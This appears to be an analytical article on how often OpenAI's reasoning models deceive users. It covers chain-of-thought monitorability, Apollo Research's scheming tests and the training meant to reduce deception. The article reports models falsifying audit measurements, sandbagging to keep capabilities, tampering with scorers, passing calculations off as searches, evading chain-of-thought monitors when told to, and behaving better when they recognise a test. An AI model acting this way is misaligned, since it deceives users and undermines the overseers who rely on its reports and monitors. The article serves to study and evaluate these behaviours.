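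Astra is also far better at controlling its reasoning. It followed the instruction in 60.9% of cases where its chain of thought was 750 to 1,250 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). In one example, OpenAI told it to think about anything except the question, and it described sunlight on a wooden desk and dust in the air but still answered correctly.

The table lists OpenAI's results for each model. OpenAI changed the monitor and some of the tests, so monitorability comparisons are most reliable within a row.

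| Model | Monitorability from the chain of thought | Controllability |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | Lower than GPT-5 Thinking | Low |
| GPT-5 Thinking | Higher than o3 | Low, similar to o3 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | Slightly lower than GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.2% at 10,000 characters |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | Somewhat lower than GPT-5 Thinking | 0.3% at 10,000 characters |
| GPT-5.5 | Comparable to the GPT-5 series | 1.7% at 750–1,250 tokens |
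| GPT-5.6 Sol | Higher than GPT-6 Astra | 16.1% at 750–1,250 tokens |
| GPT-6 Astra | Lower than GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.9% at 750–1,250 tokens |

The differences among the lowest controllability scores mean little. OpenAI later reported a score of 0.5% for GPT-5.2 Thinking at 50,000 characters, higher than its 0.2% at 10,000, although longer chains of thought are normally harder to control. The rise from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and then to Astra is much too large to dismiss this way.

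OpenAI also tested whether Astra could evade its monitors when told to. It sometimes could, especially when the monitor had access only to the chain of thought. Monitors that also had access to the model's actions generally did much better, though they also missed some cases. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text. Most of these results come from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, so they show its ability to do so more than its tendency. In OpenAI's other alignment tests, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

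The cause of the rise in controllability is still unclear. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that no significant direct grading of the chain of thought was involved, and quite confident that changes to the model's architecture were not the cause. It found that controllability rose during reinforcement learning, along with the model's ability to do tasks without writing out its reasoning. If that ability is the cause, a model can become harder to monitor as it becomes more capable, even when its developer avoids penalising bad thoughts.

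According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so allow more computation without written text. Several outside experts feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until models' reasoning became completely opaque. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, urged OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

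Astra's results mean that OpenAI can't assume a recall of 84% for newer models. They don't cast doubt on the 2025 comparison between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, since both models had low controllability and GPT-5 Thinking was easier to monitor. When a chain of thought is empty, a monitor needs the record of the model's actions to catch a false claim about a search. OpenAI's production monitoring for misaligned behaviour in Astra includes the model's actions and tool outputs.

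## The training changes credited, and OpenAI's controlled tests

OpenAI attributes the lower deception rate to a change in training. It trained GPT-5 Thinking on tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded the model for admitting that it could not complete them. It also compared the model with o3 on tasks with a built-in obstacle, so both had the same opportunity to deceive.

### Rewarding an honest admission

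OpenAI built the training around situations in which its earlier reasoning models had been especially deceptive. Some were coding tasks the model could not complete because it lacked network access or hardware, or because the task was far too large. Others required a tool, such as a web browser, that OpenAI had switched off or set to return error codes. OpenAI also removed essential content from users' requests, such as an image the user was asking about.

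OpenAI has not published its reward values, but a made-up coding task shows how this training changes which answer gets the higher reward. A user asks the model to speed up a program on a graphics card and report the new running time, but the machine has no graphics card. The model can invent a time or admit that it could not run the program. Suppose an ordinary grader catches 70% of invented times, gives a reward of 1 for those it misses, and gives nothing for an admission. Inventing a time then earns 0.3 on average, while admitting failure earns 0. In the new kind of task, OpenAI has deliberately removed the card, so the grader can be told in advance that any reported time is false. Inventing a time now earns 0 and admitting failure earns 1.

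The people who built the task can give the grader the one fact it needs, that the task was impossible, so the grader no longer has to be capable enough to catch the lie unaided.

The obvious risk is that the model learns to give up too easily. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, used a reward rule that guards against this by mixing solvable and unsolvable mathematics problems. On a solvable problem, only the correct answer earns 1. On an unsolvable one, only "I don't know" does. If a model thinks a problem is unsolvable with probability *u*, and would solve it with probability *s* if it were solvable, then "I don't know" pays better whenever

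*u* > (1 − *u*) × *s*.

With *s* at 0.6, the model should admit defeat when it estimates more than a 37.5% chance that the problem is unsolvable, and should try when the estimate is lower. The rule encourages the model to work out whether the problem is solvable.

A cruder reward can teach a model to refuse nearly every question. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trained search agents with a fixed reward for refusing to answer, and a reward of 0.05 was enough to produce an agent that refused 99.9% of the time. This is probably because an agent early in training finds the right answer in fewer than one in twenty attempts, so refusing brings a higher average reward than trying. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that adjusting the reward for "I don't know" directly controls the trade-off between accuracy and hallucination.

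On SimpleQA without web access, GPT-5 Thinking answered 55% of questions correctly and 40% incorrectly, which means it declined only about 5%. By comparison, o3 answered 54% correctly and declined almost none. GPT-5 Thinking still guessed at most of the facts it didn't know, so whatever it learned about admitting failure did not become a general habit of admitting ignorance.

### The four tests

OpenAI's controlled tests cover the same three situations as the training, plus a public benchmark of unanswerable questions. The table also gives the count in ChatGPT traffic for comparison.

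| Test | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking | GPT-5 Thinking's rate as a share of o3's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding with an obstacle, deception rate | 0.47 | 0.17 | 36% |
| Browsing with broken tools, deception rate | 0.61 | 0.11 | 18% |
| CharXiv with images removed, deception rate | 0.87 | 0.09 | 10% |
| AbstentionBench, recall (higher is better) | 0.44 | 0.53 | 84%, counting failures to abstain |
| ChatGPT traffic, flag rate | 4.8% | 2.1% | 44% |

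In OpenAI's coding test, GPT-5 Thinking was less deceptive than o3 on 10 of the 11 types of obstacle, and it was more likely to acknowledge that it could not solve the task. If the two models were equally deceptive and each type were a coin flip, GPT-5 Thinking would do better on at least 10 of 11 only about 0.6% of the time. The breadth of the improvement also suggests that the model learned more than a single narrow behavior, such as mentioning a missing network connection.

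CharXiv is a benchmark of questions about charts. OpenAI removed every chart and kept the questions, so the honest response was to point out that the chart was missing. o3 answered anyway in 87% of cases.

Those answers may not all have been deceptive. OpenAI's launch announcement describes them as "confident answers about non-existent images". If o3's chain of thought noted that the chart was missing and the answer described it anyway, the answer was deceptive by OpenAI's definition. If o3 never detected that the chart was missing, the answer was closer to an honest error, although it still implied that the model had looked at something. According to the announcement, GPT-5 also "more accurately recognizes when tasks can't be completed", which is partly an improvement in perception. Some of the drop from 87% to 9% could therefore come from better detection of missing images rather than greater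 honesty.

Research on other models suggests that recognizing an unsolvable problem is often easier than declining to answer it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models have an internal understanding of whether a problem is solvable but fail to decline when it isn't. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap in the text that models write, where the chains of thought expressed more uncertainty than the final answers, which remained definite.

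Kirichenko and colleagues built AbstentionBench from 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions. One question asks how much prednisone to give a dog that needs 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't give the dog's weight. Others rest on a false premise, have no known answer, or depend on personal opinion or recent events. Recall is how often the model abstains on questions that call for it, and abstaining can include adding a caveat or answering only in part. In the original study, a small language model judged the responses, and it was right on 88% of a hand-labelled sample.

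GPT-5 Thinking's recall of 0.53 means that it still gave a definite answer to 47% of the questions on which it should have held back, compared with 56% for o3. This improvement is much smaller than in the other tests, perhaps because many of these questions don't resemble the training OpenAI describes. That training included missing content but, as far as OpenAI reports, no false premises or matters of opinion. The test also measures more than honesty, because a model that answers a question with a false premise may not have noticed the problem.

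OpenAI doesn't report precision for this test, which is the share of the model's abstentions that were appropriate. A model can raise its recall by abstaining on every question, but this is less of a worry here because GPT-5 Thinking rarely declined to answer SimpleQA questions.

### Separating occasion from disposition

A model that deceives users only when something goes wrong has a deception rate of

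P(deception) = P(obstacle) × P(deception given an obstacle).

The first factor is how often the model has occasion to deceive, and the second is its disposition to do so. In the coding, browsing and missing-image tests, the first factor is 1 because OpenAI put an obstacle in every task. The lower rates in these tests must therefore come from the second factor, though in the missing-image test that factor also includes whether the model notices that the images are missing.

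In ordinary use, the first factor has probably fallen too. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers*, GPT-5 is better at handling tool errors, so it should have fewer failures to hide.

The rate fell less in ChatGPT than in the tests, although one might expect it to have fallen further because both factors should have improved. GPT-5 Thinking's rate was 44% of o3's in ChatGPT traffic, compared with 36% in the coding test, 18% in the browsing test and 10% in the missing-image test. Taken literally, the formula would mean that GPT-5 Thinking met more obstacles than o3. If its disposition in ChatGPT improved as much as in the coding test, it must have met obstacles 1.2 times as often (0.44 / 0.36). The browsing test would imply 2.4 times as often and the missing-image test 4.2 times.

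A small increase in the number of obstacles is possible, because people may bring harder problems to a newer model, but a fourfold increase is hard to believe. More likely, the improvement in the tests did not carry over fully to ChatGPT, where obstacles come in many more forms. For example, if 68% of o3's deception came from situations like the broken browser, and that portion fell to 18% of its former level while the other 32% did not change, total deception would be 44% of o3's with the same number of obstacles.

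False alarms could also explain the gap between the tests and the ChatGPT count, because they stay in the count however honest the newer model becomes. With a false-positive rate of 0.5% and equal recall for both models, GPT-5 Thinking's true rate would be 37% of o3's, almost the same as in the coding test. With a false-positive rate of 1.5%, it would be 18%, the same as in the browsing test.

The formula also leaves out deception that doesn't require an obstacle. o3 didn't need to encounter one to claim that it used a MacBook Pro, and training on impossible tasks might do little to discourage that kind of fabrication. The missing citations, which became more common in GPT-5 Thinking, may not involve an obstacle either.

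For these reasons, dividing 44% by a test result doesn't reliably estimate how the number of occasions to bluff changed. But the tests make it hard to argue that the whole drop came from fewer occasions. That would require GPT-5 Thinking to bluff as often as o3 when it ran into trouble in ChatGPT, even though it bluffed at least 64% less often in each of the three tests with a guaranteed obstacle.

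OpenAI could measure the second factor, how each model behaves after a tool error, more directly by calculating the flag rate among ChatGPT conversations that contained one. Its logs should identify those conversations. The system card reports only the overall flag rate and its breakdown by type of deception.

### Whether the training caused the improvement

OpenAI says that "our interventions have reduced gpt-5-thinking's deception rate". The standard way to check such a claim is an ablation, in which researchers train the same model with and without one intervention and compare the results. The system card reports no ablation for the impossible tasks. For deception, OpenAI offers only the comparison between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways. The system card does mention internal controlled experiments for another change, safe completions, which trains the model to give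 the most helpful answer that is still safe instead of refusing.

Several of those differences could affect deception. OpenAI trained the GPT-5 models to browse more effectively and make fewer factual errors. It also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal, and a less sycophantic model may be more likely to deliver bad news.

A less obvious difference is the length of the reasoning. According to OpenAI, GPT-5 Thinking outperformed o3 with 50–80% fewer output tokens. Kirichenko and colleagues capped the reasoning of s1, an open model, at limits ranging from 512 to 4,096 tokens. With more reasoning, its accuracy improved, but its abstention stayed flat or got worse, depending on the dataset. They got mixed results when they varied the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that abstention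 improved when training rewarded models for stopping once they detected that information was missing. GPT-5 Thinking might therefore have become somewhat better at admitting missing information by reasoning more briefly.

Shi and colleagues ran the kind of comparison that is missing for GPT-5 Thinking, though on much smaller models. They trained four open models on competition mathematics with ordinary reinforcement learning. Then they repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable versions, using the reward rule described earlier. The table shows how often each model answered "I don't know" to unanswerable questions.

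| Model | Maths problems, ordinary training | Maths problems, with 10% unanswerable | Factual questions, ordinary training | Factual questions, with 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% |

For three of the four models, including a small share of unanswerable problems in training made a large difference. The smallest model barely changed on mathematics until these problems made up 30% of its training. Accuracy on solvable problems usually fell by five percentage points or less, although it fell by ten on a set of 40 competition problems.

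The transfer to factual questions is the most relevant result for OpenAI, because the training contained only mathematics, but it also needs the most careful interpretation. All the answerable questions in the evaluation were mathematical, so a model that says "I don't know" to 99% of unanswerable factual questions might also say it to many that have answers. Every training problem also included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know, which ChatGPT users seldom give.

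The experiments also support OpenAI's explanation of where the problem comes from. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of the unanswerable maths problems before any reinforcement learning, but only 8% after ordinary training. Kirichenko and colleagues likewise found that two open reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the models their developers had built them from.

These experiments measure refusals, which are only a proxy for deception. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) measured deception itself, in tasks where a rater sees only part of what an agent has done. Reinforcement learning for task success raised the deception rate to nearly 100% in all three tasks, while a modified training method brought it close to zero. In one task, the reward model gave a low score to the honest agent, which always confessed its errors. This shows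 how ordinary training pushes agents toward deception.

So it's quite plausible that the impossible tasks made GPT-5 Thinking more honest. We don't know how much of the drop they account for or how far their effect extends beyond the situations OpenAI chose. In one scenario from Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, a strongly worded goal led GPT-5 to report a false value in 21% of runs, compared with 1% for o3.

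### Training a model to confess

A small experiment on confession provides the best evidence that honesty can spread from simple cases to very different ones. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations, two for each of 385 school-level questions. In one, the model gave a correct answer, and in the other a false one. The user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model learned to reply honestly.

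They tested the model on four long tasks in which its instructions gave it a goal to keep secret. In one task, the model planned a day trip for a user while sharing the user's location with an outside email address. Afterwards, an interrogator asked the model whether it had a hidden goal. The original GPT-4.1 always denied it. The fine-tuned version nearly always admitted it, and almost never claimed to have a hidden goal when it had none. It scored 0.98 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall, while the original scored 0. Under further questioning, the fine-tuned version revealed between 28% and 100% of the details of its goal, depending on the task.

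The effect depended on the model admitting its own mistakes. When Li and colleagues trained it only on the admissions, with the false answers already written into the conversation, it revealed no details of its hidden goals in any task. The admissions also had to match what the model believed. For hard questions the model consistently got wrong, training it to give the objectively correct verdict on its answers largely eliminated the effect. Training it to report its own belief instead restored much of the effect.

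OpenAI's impossible tasks seem to meet both conditions. The model runs into the obstacle itself, and an error code in its chain of thought gives it good reason to believe it has failed. This makes it more plausible that the training could improve the model's honesty in situations it didn't cover. However, Li and colleagues showed their model examples to imitate, whereas OpenAI used reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues' model also confessed only when asked, and most ChatGPT users will never ask whether a search really took place.

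Some of the confessions may also have been disobedience. The model had been instructed to keep its hidden goals secret, and the fine-tuning made it less likely to follow system instructions in general. When a system instruction conflicted with a user's request, the model's compliance with the system instruction fell from 72% to 61%. Li and colleagues think this probably contributed to the result but was not the main cause.

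The fine-tuned model still completed its hidden goals and evaded a monitor about as often as before, so the training changed only what it said when questioned. The same could be partly true of GPT-5 Thinking. Under OpenAI's definition, a coding model that tampers with a test and says so is not deceptive, so the deception rate could fall a long way even if the model took just as many shortcuts.

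## Tests by outside evaluators, and whether the models knew they were tested

Before GPT-5's release, Apollo Research tested GPT-5 Thinking in situations that give a model a reason to deceive. The model deceived about half as often as o3, though it sometimes recognised that it was being tested.

### Apollo's comparison of GPT-5 Thinking with o3

Apollo counts covert actions, which OpenAI and Apollo define as "deliberate withholding or distortion of task-relevant information". This is narrower than OpenAI's definition of deception because the act must be deliberate, but broader because the victim need not be the user. GPT-5 Thinking's covert actions included sending false measurements to auditors and using a tool it had promised not to use. It also sandbagged, or deliberately did badly on a test, to avoid losing capabilities it needed for a long-term goal.

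Apollo Research measured how often each model took a covert action in 24 environments (scripted scenarios with instructions, tools and a temptation) and averaged the rates. The average was 5.12% for o3 and 2.46% for GPT-5 Thinking, a drop of 52%. Both figures are close to the flag rates in ChatGPT traffic, 4.8% and 2.1%, only by coincidence, since harsher or milder scenarios would have produced different rates.

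The GPT-5 system card had given higher figures, roughly 8% for o3 and 4% for GPT-5 Thinking. Apollo later adopted a stricter definition of a covert action in one environment, the Impossible Coding Task, where an agent under pressure can submit code and falsely claim to have finished the job. The rate in that environment fell from 57% to 2.1%. If all 24 environments count equally, a 57% rate in one adds 2.4 percentage points to the average, more than half of the original 4%.

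GPT-5 Thinking's rate was about half of o3's under either definition, so the comparison between the models is more reliable than the rates themselves. But the environment where the rates changed so much is also the one closest to everyday deception in ChatGPT. In OpenAI's own coding test, GPT-5 Thinking's deception rate was 17%. The rates depend heavily on what counts as a false claim of success.

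Apollo also tested a "helpful-only" version of GPT-5, a research variant that OpenAI trains to comply with requests the released model would refuse. This version took covert actions in 28.36% of cases, more than 11 times the released model's rate. The released model's honesty therefore seems to depend heavily on training that the helpful-only version lacks. No public ablation tests the effect of OpenAI's impossible tasks, and this comparison is the closest public evidence. But the two versions may differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that those tasks caused the gap.

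### Log falsification

GPT-5 Thinking did worse than o3 in an environment called log falsification. The model works for an organisation and has tools to take measurements and report them to an auditor. The measurements exceed a required limit, and an honest report could lead regulators to shut the organisation down. In one version, the model's goal is to keep an aircraft in service. The model can report the true value or make up an acceptable one, and Apollo also checks whether it sticks to a false value during the audit.

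Apollo varied how strongly the instructions stated the goal. The weak wording was roughly "Your goal is X", and the strong wording added that nothing else mattered.

| Result | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking | GPT-5 helpful-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak goal: reported a false value | 0% | 3% | 93% |
| Weak goal: stuck to it during the audit | 0% | 3% | 93% |
| Strong goal: reported a false value | 1% | 21% | 99% |
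| Strong goal: stuck to it during the audit | 1% | 18% | 99% |

The stronger wording raised GPT-5 Thinking's rate from 3.4% to 21%. In its chain of thought, it typically reasoned that the stated goal overrode its default policy of honesty. With the weaker wording, it tended to invent convoluted excuses. For example, when it had to report a refrigerator's temperature, it made up a backup refrigerator and a temperature for it. Apollo saw similar rationalisations even where the model recognised elsewhere in its reasoning that the action was deceptive.

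If the strong-goal version is one of the 24 environments in the average, it accounts for about a third of GPT-5 Thinking's overall rate. Without it, the averages would be about 5.3% for o3 and 1.7% for GPT-5 Thinking. So GPT-5 Thinking improved on o3 in most situations by more than the overall average shows, but did clearly worse in this one.

One possible reason is that GPT-5 Thinking takes instructions more literally. OpenAI says it improved instruction following in GPT-5, and a model that follows instructions closely may give more weight to being told that only one goal matters. Few people include such an instruction in everyday ChatGPT requests, but a business building an agent on the model might, and a lower flag rate in ChatGPT would give that business little reassurance.

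### Whether GPT-5 Thinking recognised the tests

Apollo had o3 search GPT-5 Thinking's chains of thought for two kinds of reasoning that would suggest the model knew it was being tested. *Grader awareness* means reasoning about the purpose of the environment and what behaviour it rewards. *Alignment-evaluation awareness* is a special case in which the model reasons that the environment is testing its honesty, alignment or ethics. If such reasoning appeared even once, o3 labelled the whole sample as aware.

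| Kind of awareness | All samples | Samples with a covert action |
|---|---|---|
| Grader awareness | 48.0% | 72.4% |
| Alignment-evaluation awareness | 14.4% | 7.2% |

The second row seems to weaken the comparison with o3. If GPT-5 Thinking was less likely to deceive when it recognised an alignment test, some of its good behaviour might have been a response to being tested. The OpenAI system card had described the pattern in Apollo's first analysis as correlational evidence that the model's behaviour depended partly on whether it believed it was in a test.

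Apollo withdrew this reading after it improved its graders and looked at each environment separately. Awareness and covert action had a slight negative correlation across all 3,110 samples (*r* = −0.051), but this came from differences between the environments. Within most environments, the two had no significant relationship.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose Apollo runs 100 samples in an obvious test and 100 in a subtle one:

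| Environment | Covert actions in aware samples | Covert actions in unaware samples |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious test | 1 of 50 (2%) | 1 of 50 (2%) |
| Subtle test | 2 of 10 (20%) | 18 of 90 (20%) |
| Both together | 3 of 60 (5%) | 19 of 140 (14%) |

Awareness of being tested makes no difference to the model's honesty within either environment. The aware samples look much more honest in the combined figures because more of them come from the obvious test, which gives the model less incentive to deceive.

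The pattern reversed in one environment, Covert Rule Violation, where GPT-5 Thinking was *more* likely to take a covert action in samples where it recognised an alignment test (*r* = 0.271). Apollo noticed that the model reasoned much more about the ethical conflict when it went on to break the rule, which gave it more chances to mention a test.

Even the original reading would have explained little of the gap with o3. Samples with alignment-evaluation awareness made up 14.4% of the total but only 7.2% of those with a covert action, so their covert-action rate was half the average. Excluding them raises GPT-5 Thinking's rate from 2.46% to about 2.7%, still roughly half of o3's. This calculation covers only awareness that the model wrote down, and Apollo says it can't rule out that GPT-5 Thinking behaves better in its tests than in real use.

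Correlations can't show whether awareness of being tested affects a model's honesty, because something else may affect both. Apollo said it would like to add or suppress this awareness in the model's reasoning and see whether its behaviour changed. It had already worked with OpenAI on such an experiment, using o3.

### Training o3 not to scheme

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo published an experiment in which they tried to train o3 and o4-mini not to take covert actions. They used deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to read a set of written principles and reason about them before it acts. The principles prohibited covert actions and strategic deception. They also required the model to report violations, to refuse and escalate if it could not comply, and to proactively share its reasoning, intentions and actions with humans.

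They then tested the models on 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments. Other researchers had built these tests independently, with different methods and scenarios, so that a model could not pass by remembering its training tasks. o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%, and o4-mini's from 8.7% to 0.3%. Some rare but serious failures remained.

The trained models also became more aware that they were being evaluated. When the researchers edited the chain of thought, covert actions increased if they removed reasoning about being in a test and decreased if they inserted it. Because the researchers made the change themselves, this is much stronger evidence than a correlation that awareness can make a model behave better. Some of the fall from 13% to 0.4% may therefore have happened because the models recognized the tests.

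OpenAI also tested the training using Chat Deception, an internal evaluation with conversations representative of production data and realistic prompts that might lead a model to deceive. The deception rate fell from 31.4% to 14.2%, a drop of 55%, compared with 97% for o3 on the scheming tests. OpenAI does not fully understand why the improvement was smaller, but suggests awareness of being tested as one possible factor. The two evaluations use different methods, so the difference could also be unrelated to awareness.

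The experiment casts doubt on Apollo's GPT-5 comparison but does not refute it. Awareness of being tested also affects o3, so it would explain GPT-5 Thinking's lower rate only if that model recognised the tests more often or changed its behaviour more when it did. Apollo's post does not give comparable awareness figures for o3.

### How awareness develops during training

A model can become more aware of tests without any training in honesty. In March 2026, OpenAI described a capabilities-focused stage of o3's training that came before any safety training. During this stage, the share of alignment-test samples in which the model wrote that it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, though none of the training tasks were alignment tests. On capability tests, the share stayed at zero.

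OpenAI uses a broader term, *metagaming*, for reasoning about grading or oversight that isn't part of the scenario itself. A model that reasons about whether hidden tests will catch its shortcut is metagaming, even if it never considers whether the situation is real. Metagaming increased on both alignment and capability tests. Longer reasoning does not fully explain the increase, since in log falsification metagaming became more common while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same.

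Metagaming does not always make a model more honest. In several alignment tests, misaligned behaviour stayed common or increased as metagaming rose. A model can also guess wrong about how it is being graded. According to Forkast, a news site, in about 70% of the samples where GPT-5.6 Sol tried to game one of Apollo's sandbagging tests, it was completely wrong about what the test measured.

Changes during training make o3's near-perfect score on log falsification harder to interpret. Late in capability training, the model misbehaved in 95.2% of samples, about as often as GPT-5's helpful-only version. By release, that rate had fallen to 0.7%, and metagaming in the same environment had fallen from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI says o3 may have learned to act honestly for the right reasons, or may have learned not to write its metagaming down, and it is still working on a way to distinguish the two.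 The same doubt applies to every awareness figure that comes from reading a chain of thought.

### Awareness in real conversations

Models rarely write about being tested when they talk to real users. Williams and colleagues measured this in GPT-5.2 Thinking, using about 300,000 ChatGPT responses and a range of standard tests. They counted how often the chain of thought showed awareness of an alignment test and how often it contained metagaming. They also gave complete conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each was real or an evaluation.

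| Conversations | Awareness of an alignment test | Metagaming | Classified as an evaluation when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT traffic | 0.018% | 0.12% | 5.38% |
| Scheming tests | 26.80% | 61.87% | 99.99% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 1.20% | 76.03% | 100% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 0% | 29.06% | 100% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 0% | 1.46% | 99.93% |

Awareness of an alignment test was nearly 1,500 times as common in the scheming tests as in ChatGPT. OpenAI's March 2026 study also found that metagaming was rare in ChatGPT, where manual review confirmed it in about 0.03% of sampled responses.

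At these rates, suspecting a test could hardly have affected a deception count in ChatGPT traffic. If GPT-5 Thinking suspected an alignment test as often as GPT-5.2 Thinking did, in 0.018% of responses, and would otherwise have deceived the user in all of them, its flag rate would have been at most 0.018 percentage points higher. The gap with o3 was 2.7 points.

The model might also have suspected a test without writing it down. The last column of the table shows how often a model, when asked, mistakes a real conversation for a test. If GPT-5 Thinking silently treated 5.38% of conversations as tests, behaved perfectly in all of them, and would otherwise have been flagged as often as o3, its flagged rate would fall by about 0.26 percentage points (5.38% × 4.8%), or about a tenth of the gap between the two models. The 5.38% comes from a later model, but the rate for GPT-5 Thinking would have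 to be far higher to explain much of the gap.

Most of the real conversations that the detector mistook for tests involved users trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. The actual tests were recognizable by obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py.

OpenAI's own deception tests, with broken browsers and missing images, may be just as easy to recognise as tests. This could be another reason GPT-5 Thinking improved more in those tests than in ChatGPT traffic. OpenAI did not publish awareness rates for them, so there is no way to tell how much awareness contributed.

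A model might also behave well in production because it expects to be monitored, even if it knows that the user is real. OpenAI warns that such a model could misbehave when it thinks its actions are less likely to be logged, for example where data retention is sensitive. The production count relies on logged conversations, so it could miss those cases. However, none of the metagaming that OpenAI's reviewers confirmed in production involved awareness of the deployment environment, so this remains mostly a concern about future models.

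### Other outside tests

METR, which had caught o3 tampering with a scorer, spent three weeks evaluating GPT-5 Thinking before its release. It used an automated monitor to review 789 runs, in some cases with access to the model's reasoning, and found no clear evidence of sandbagging. METR staff also read transcripts and found that the model sometimes reasoned about being tested and changed its approach to suit the kind of test. In one run it correctly named the METR task it was working on, but in others it named the wrong task or organisation.

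METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) adds that the monitoring caught many cases of GPT-5 cheating. It gives no honesty rate for GPT-5 Thinking or o3, and METR's main question was whether GPT-5 could pose catastrophic risks by acting on its own.

METR also asked OpenAI for assurances about how it had trained the model. According to the system card's summary, OpenAI said there had been "no direct training pressure" on GPT-5 Thinking to hide misaligned reasoning in its chain of thought. This addresses the worry that training merely taught the model to conceal deception from the monitor, but the assurance comes from OpenAI, and METR did not inspect the training.

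Microsoft's AI Red Team judged GPT-5 Thinking qualitatively safer than o3 across a group of risks that included deception. More than 70 of the company's experts tested GPT-5 Thinking by hand, and automated tools ran almost a million adversarial conversations. The published summary gives no separate result for deception, and its examples are about malware and attempts to bypass safeguards.

These outside tests broadly support OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 Thinking is less deceptive than o3, but only Apollo's quantifies the difference. A low rate of deception may also become less reassuring as models improve. METR (2026) reported substantial situational awareness in GPT-5.6 Sol and warned that it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because those models may have learned to evade detection.

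No outside evaluator appears to have checked the 4.8% and 2.1% figures. Apollo had limited access to GPT-5 Thinking's reasoning, but only in its own tests, and the ChatGPT conversations are private. Williams and colleagues suggest that outsiders could instead run a model on WildChat, a public collection of older ChatGPT conversations. Estimates made this way, without access to the chain of thought, were off by a factor of 3.1 on average for misaligned behaviour in later GPT-5 models. The flag rate for o3 was only 2.3 times that for GPT-5 Thinking, so such an estimate could easily miss the difference unless its errors were similar for both models.

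## What happened to the rate after GPT-5

The rate rose with the next release, then fell. GPT-5.1 Thinking came out in November 2025, and OpenAI's monitors flagged 7.7% of its responses in production traffic as deceptive, 3.7 times GPT-5 Thinking's rate and 1.6 times o3's. GPT-5.2 Thinking followed a month later with a rate of 1.6%. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which accompanied GPT-5.2, reports both percentages.

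OpenAI drew these responses from pre-release A/B tests, which compare results between users given the new version of a product and users given the current one. As in August, the monitors read each model's chain of thought.

Chance can't explain the jump to 7.7%. Even with only 1,000 responses per model, the gap between GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-5.1 Thinking would be almost six standard errors. The gap between GPT-5 Thinking's 2.1% and GPT-5.2 Thinking's 1.6% could be chance, because it would reach two standard errors only with about 5,800 responses per model, and OpenAI again called its samples large without giving their size. It also measured the two rates four months apart, so they may not be strictly comparable. It is safer to say that the rate returned to roughly GPT-5 Thinking's level than to call it "slightly lower," as OpenAI does.

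OpenAI's controlled tests showed little sign of the jump. When an obstacle was guaranteed, GPT-5.1 Thinking deceived about as often as GPT-5 Thinking in coding (17.6% compared with 17%) and slightly less often with a broken browser (9.4% compared with 11%). It did much worse with missing images, answering about 34% of the questions, compared with 9% for GPT-5 Thinking. But that 25-point increase would add 5.6 points to the rate in production traffic only if about 22% of all responses involved a missing image, which is implausibly high.

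### Calculator hacking

According to Williams and colleagues, GPT-5.1 Thinking was also the first model to show calculator hacking, in which a model does a calculation in the browser tool and passes it off as a search. For example, a user might ask how much a monthly rent of €1,400 adds up to over a year. The model would enter 1,400 × 12 into the browser tool, get 16,800, and present the answer as something it had looked up.

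Although the number is right, the response is deceptive by OpenAI's definition because it misrepresents what the model did. This does little harm when the sum is simple, but it could do more in a tax calculation, where the apparent search might lead a user to think the answer has a source.

OpenAI's controlled tests were unlikely to catch calculator hacking, because they all put an obstacle in the model's way. Calculator hacking happens without one, since the model could have done the sum in its chain of thought and said so.

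Another of OpenAI's December results suggests that GPT-5.1 Thinking's deception differed in kind. OpenAI tested GPT-5.1 Thinking and GPT-5.2 Thinking on prompts representative of traffic that had previously elicited deception in ChatGPT. GPT-5.1 Thinking was deceptive in 11.8% of cases, only 1.5 times its rate in production traffic. GPT-5.2 Thinking was deceptive in 5.4%, or 3.4 times its production rate. So GPT-5.1 Thinking seems to have deceived users in many ordinary requests that had not elicited deception from earlier models. A new tendency to deceive even when nothing obstructs the task would produce this pattern, though other causes could too.

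There is little evidence about what caused calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues class it as reward hacking, which implies that training rewarded the model for something that looked like a search. OpenAI listed the behaviour for GPT-5.4 Thinking as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", so the handling of sources may have played a part. GPT-5 Thinking had done worse than o3 in only one category, which also concerned missing citations, but this could be a coincidence.

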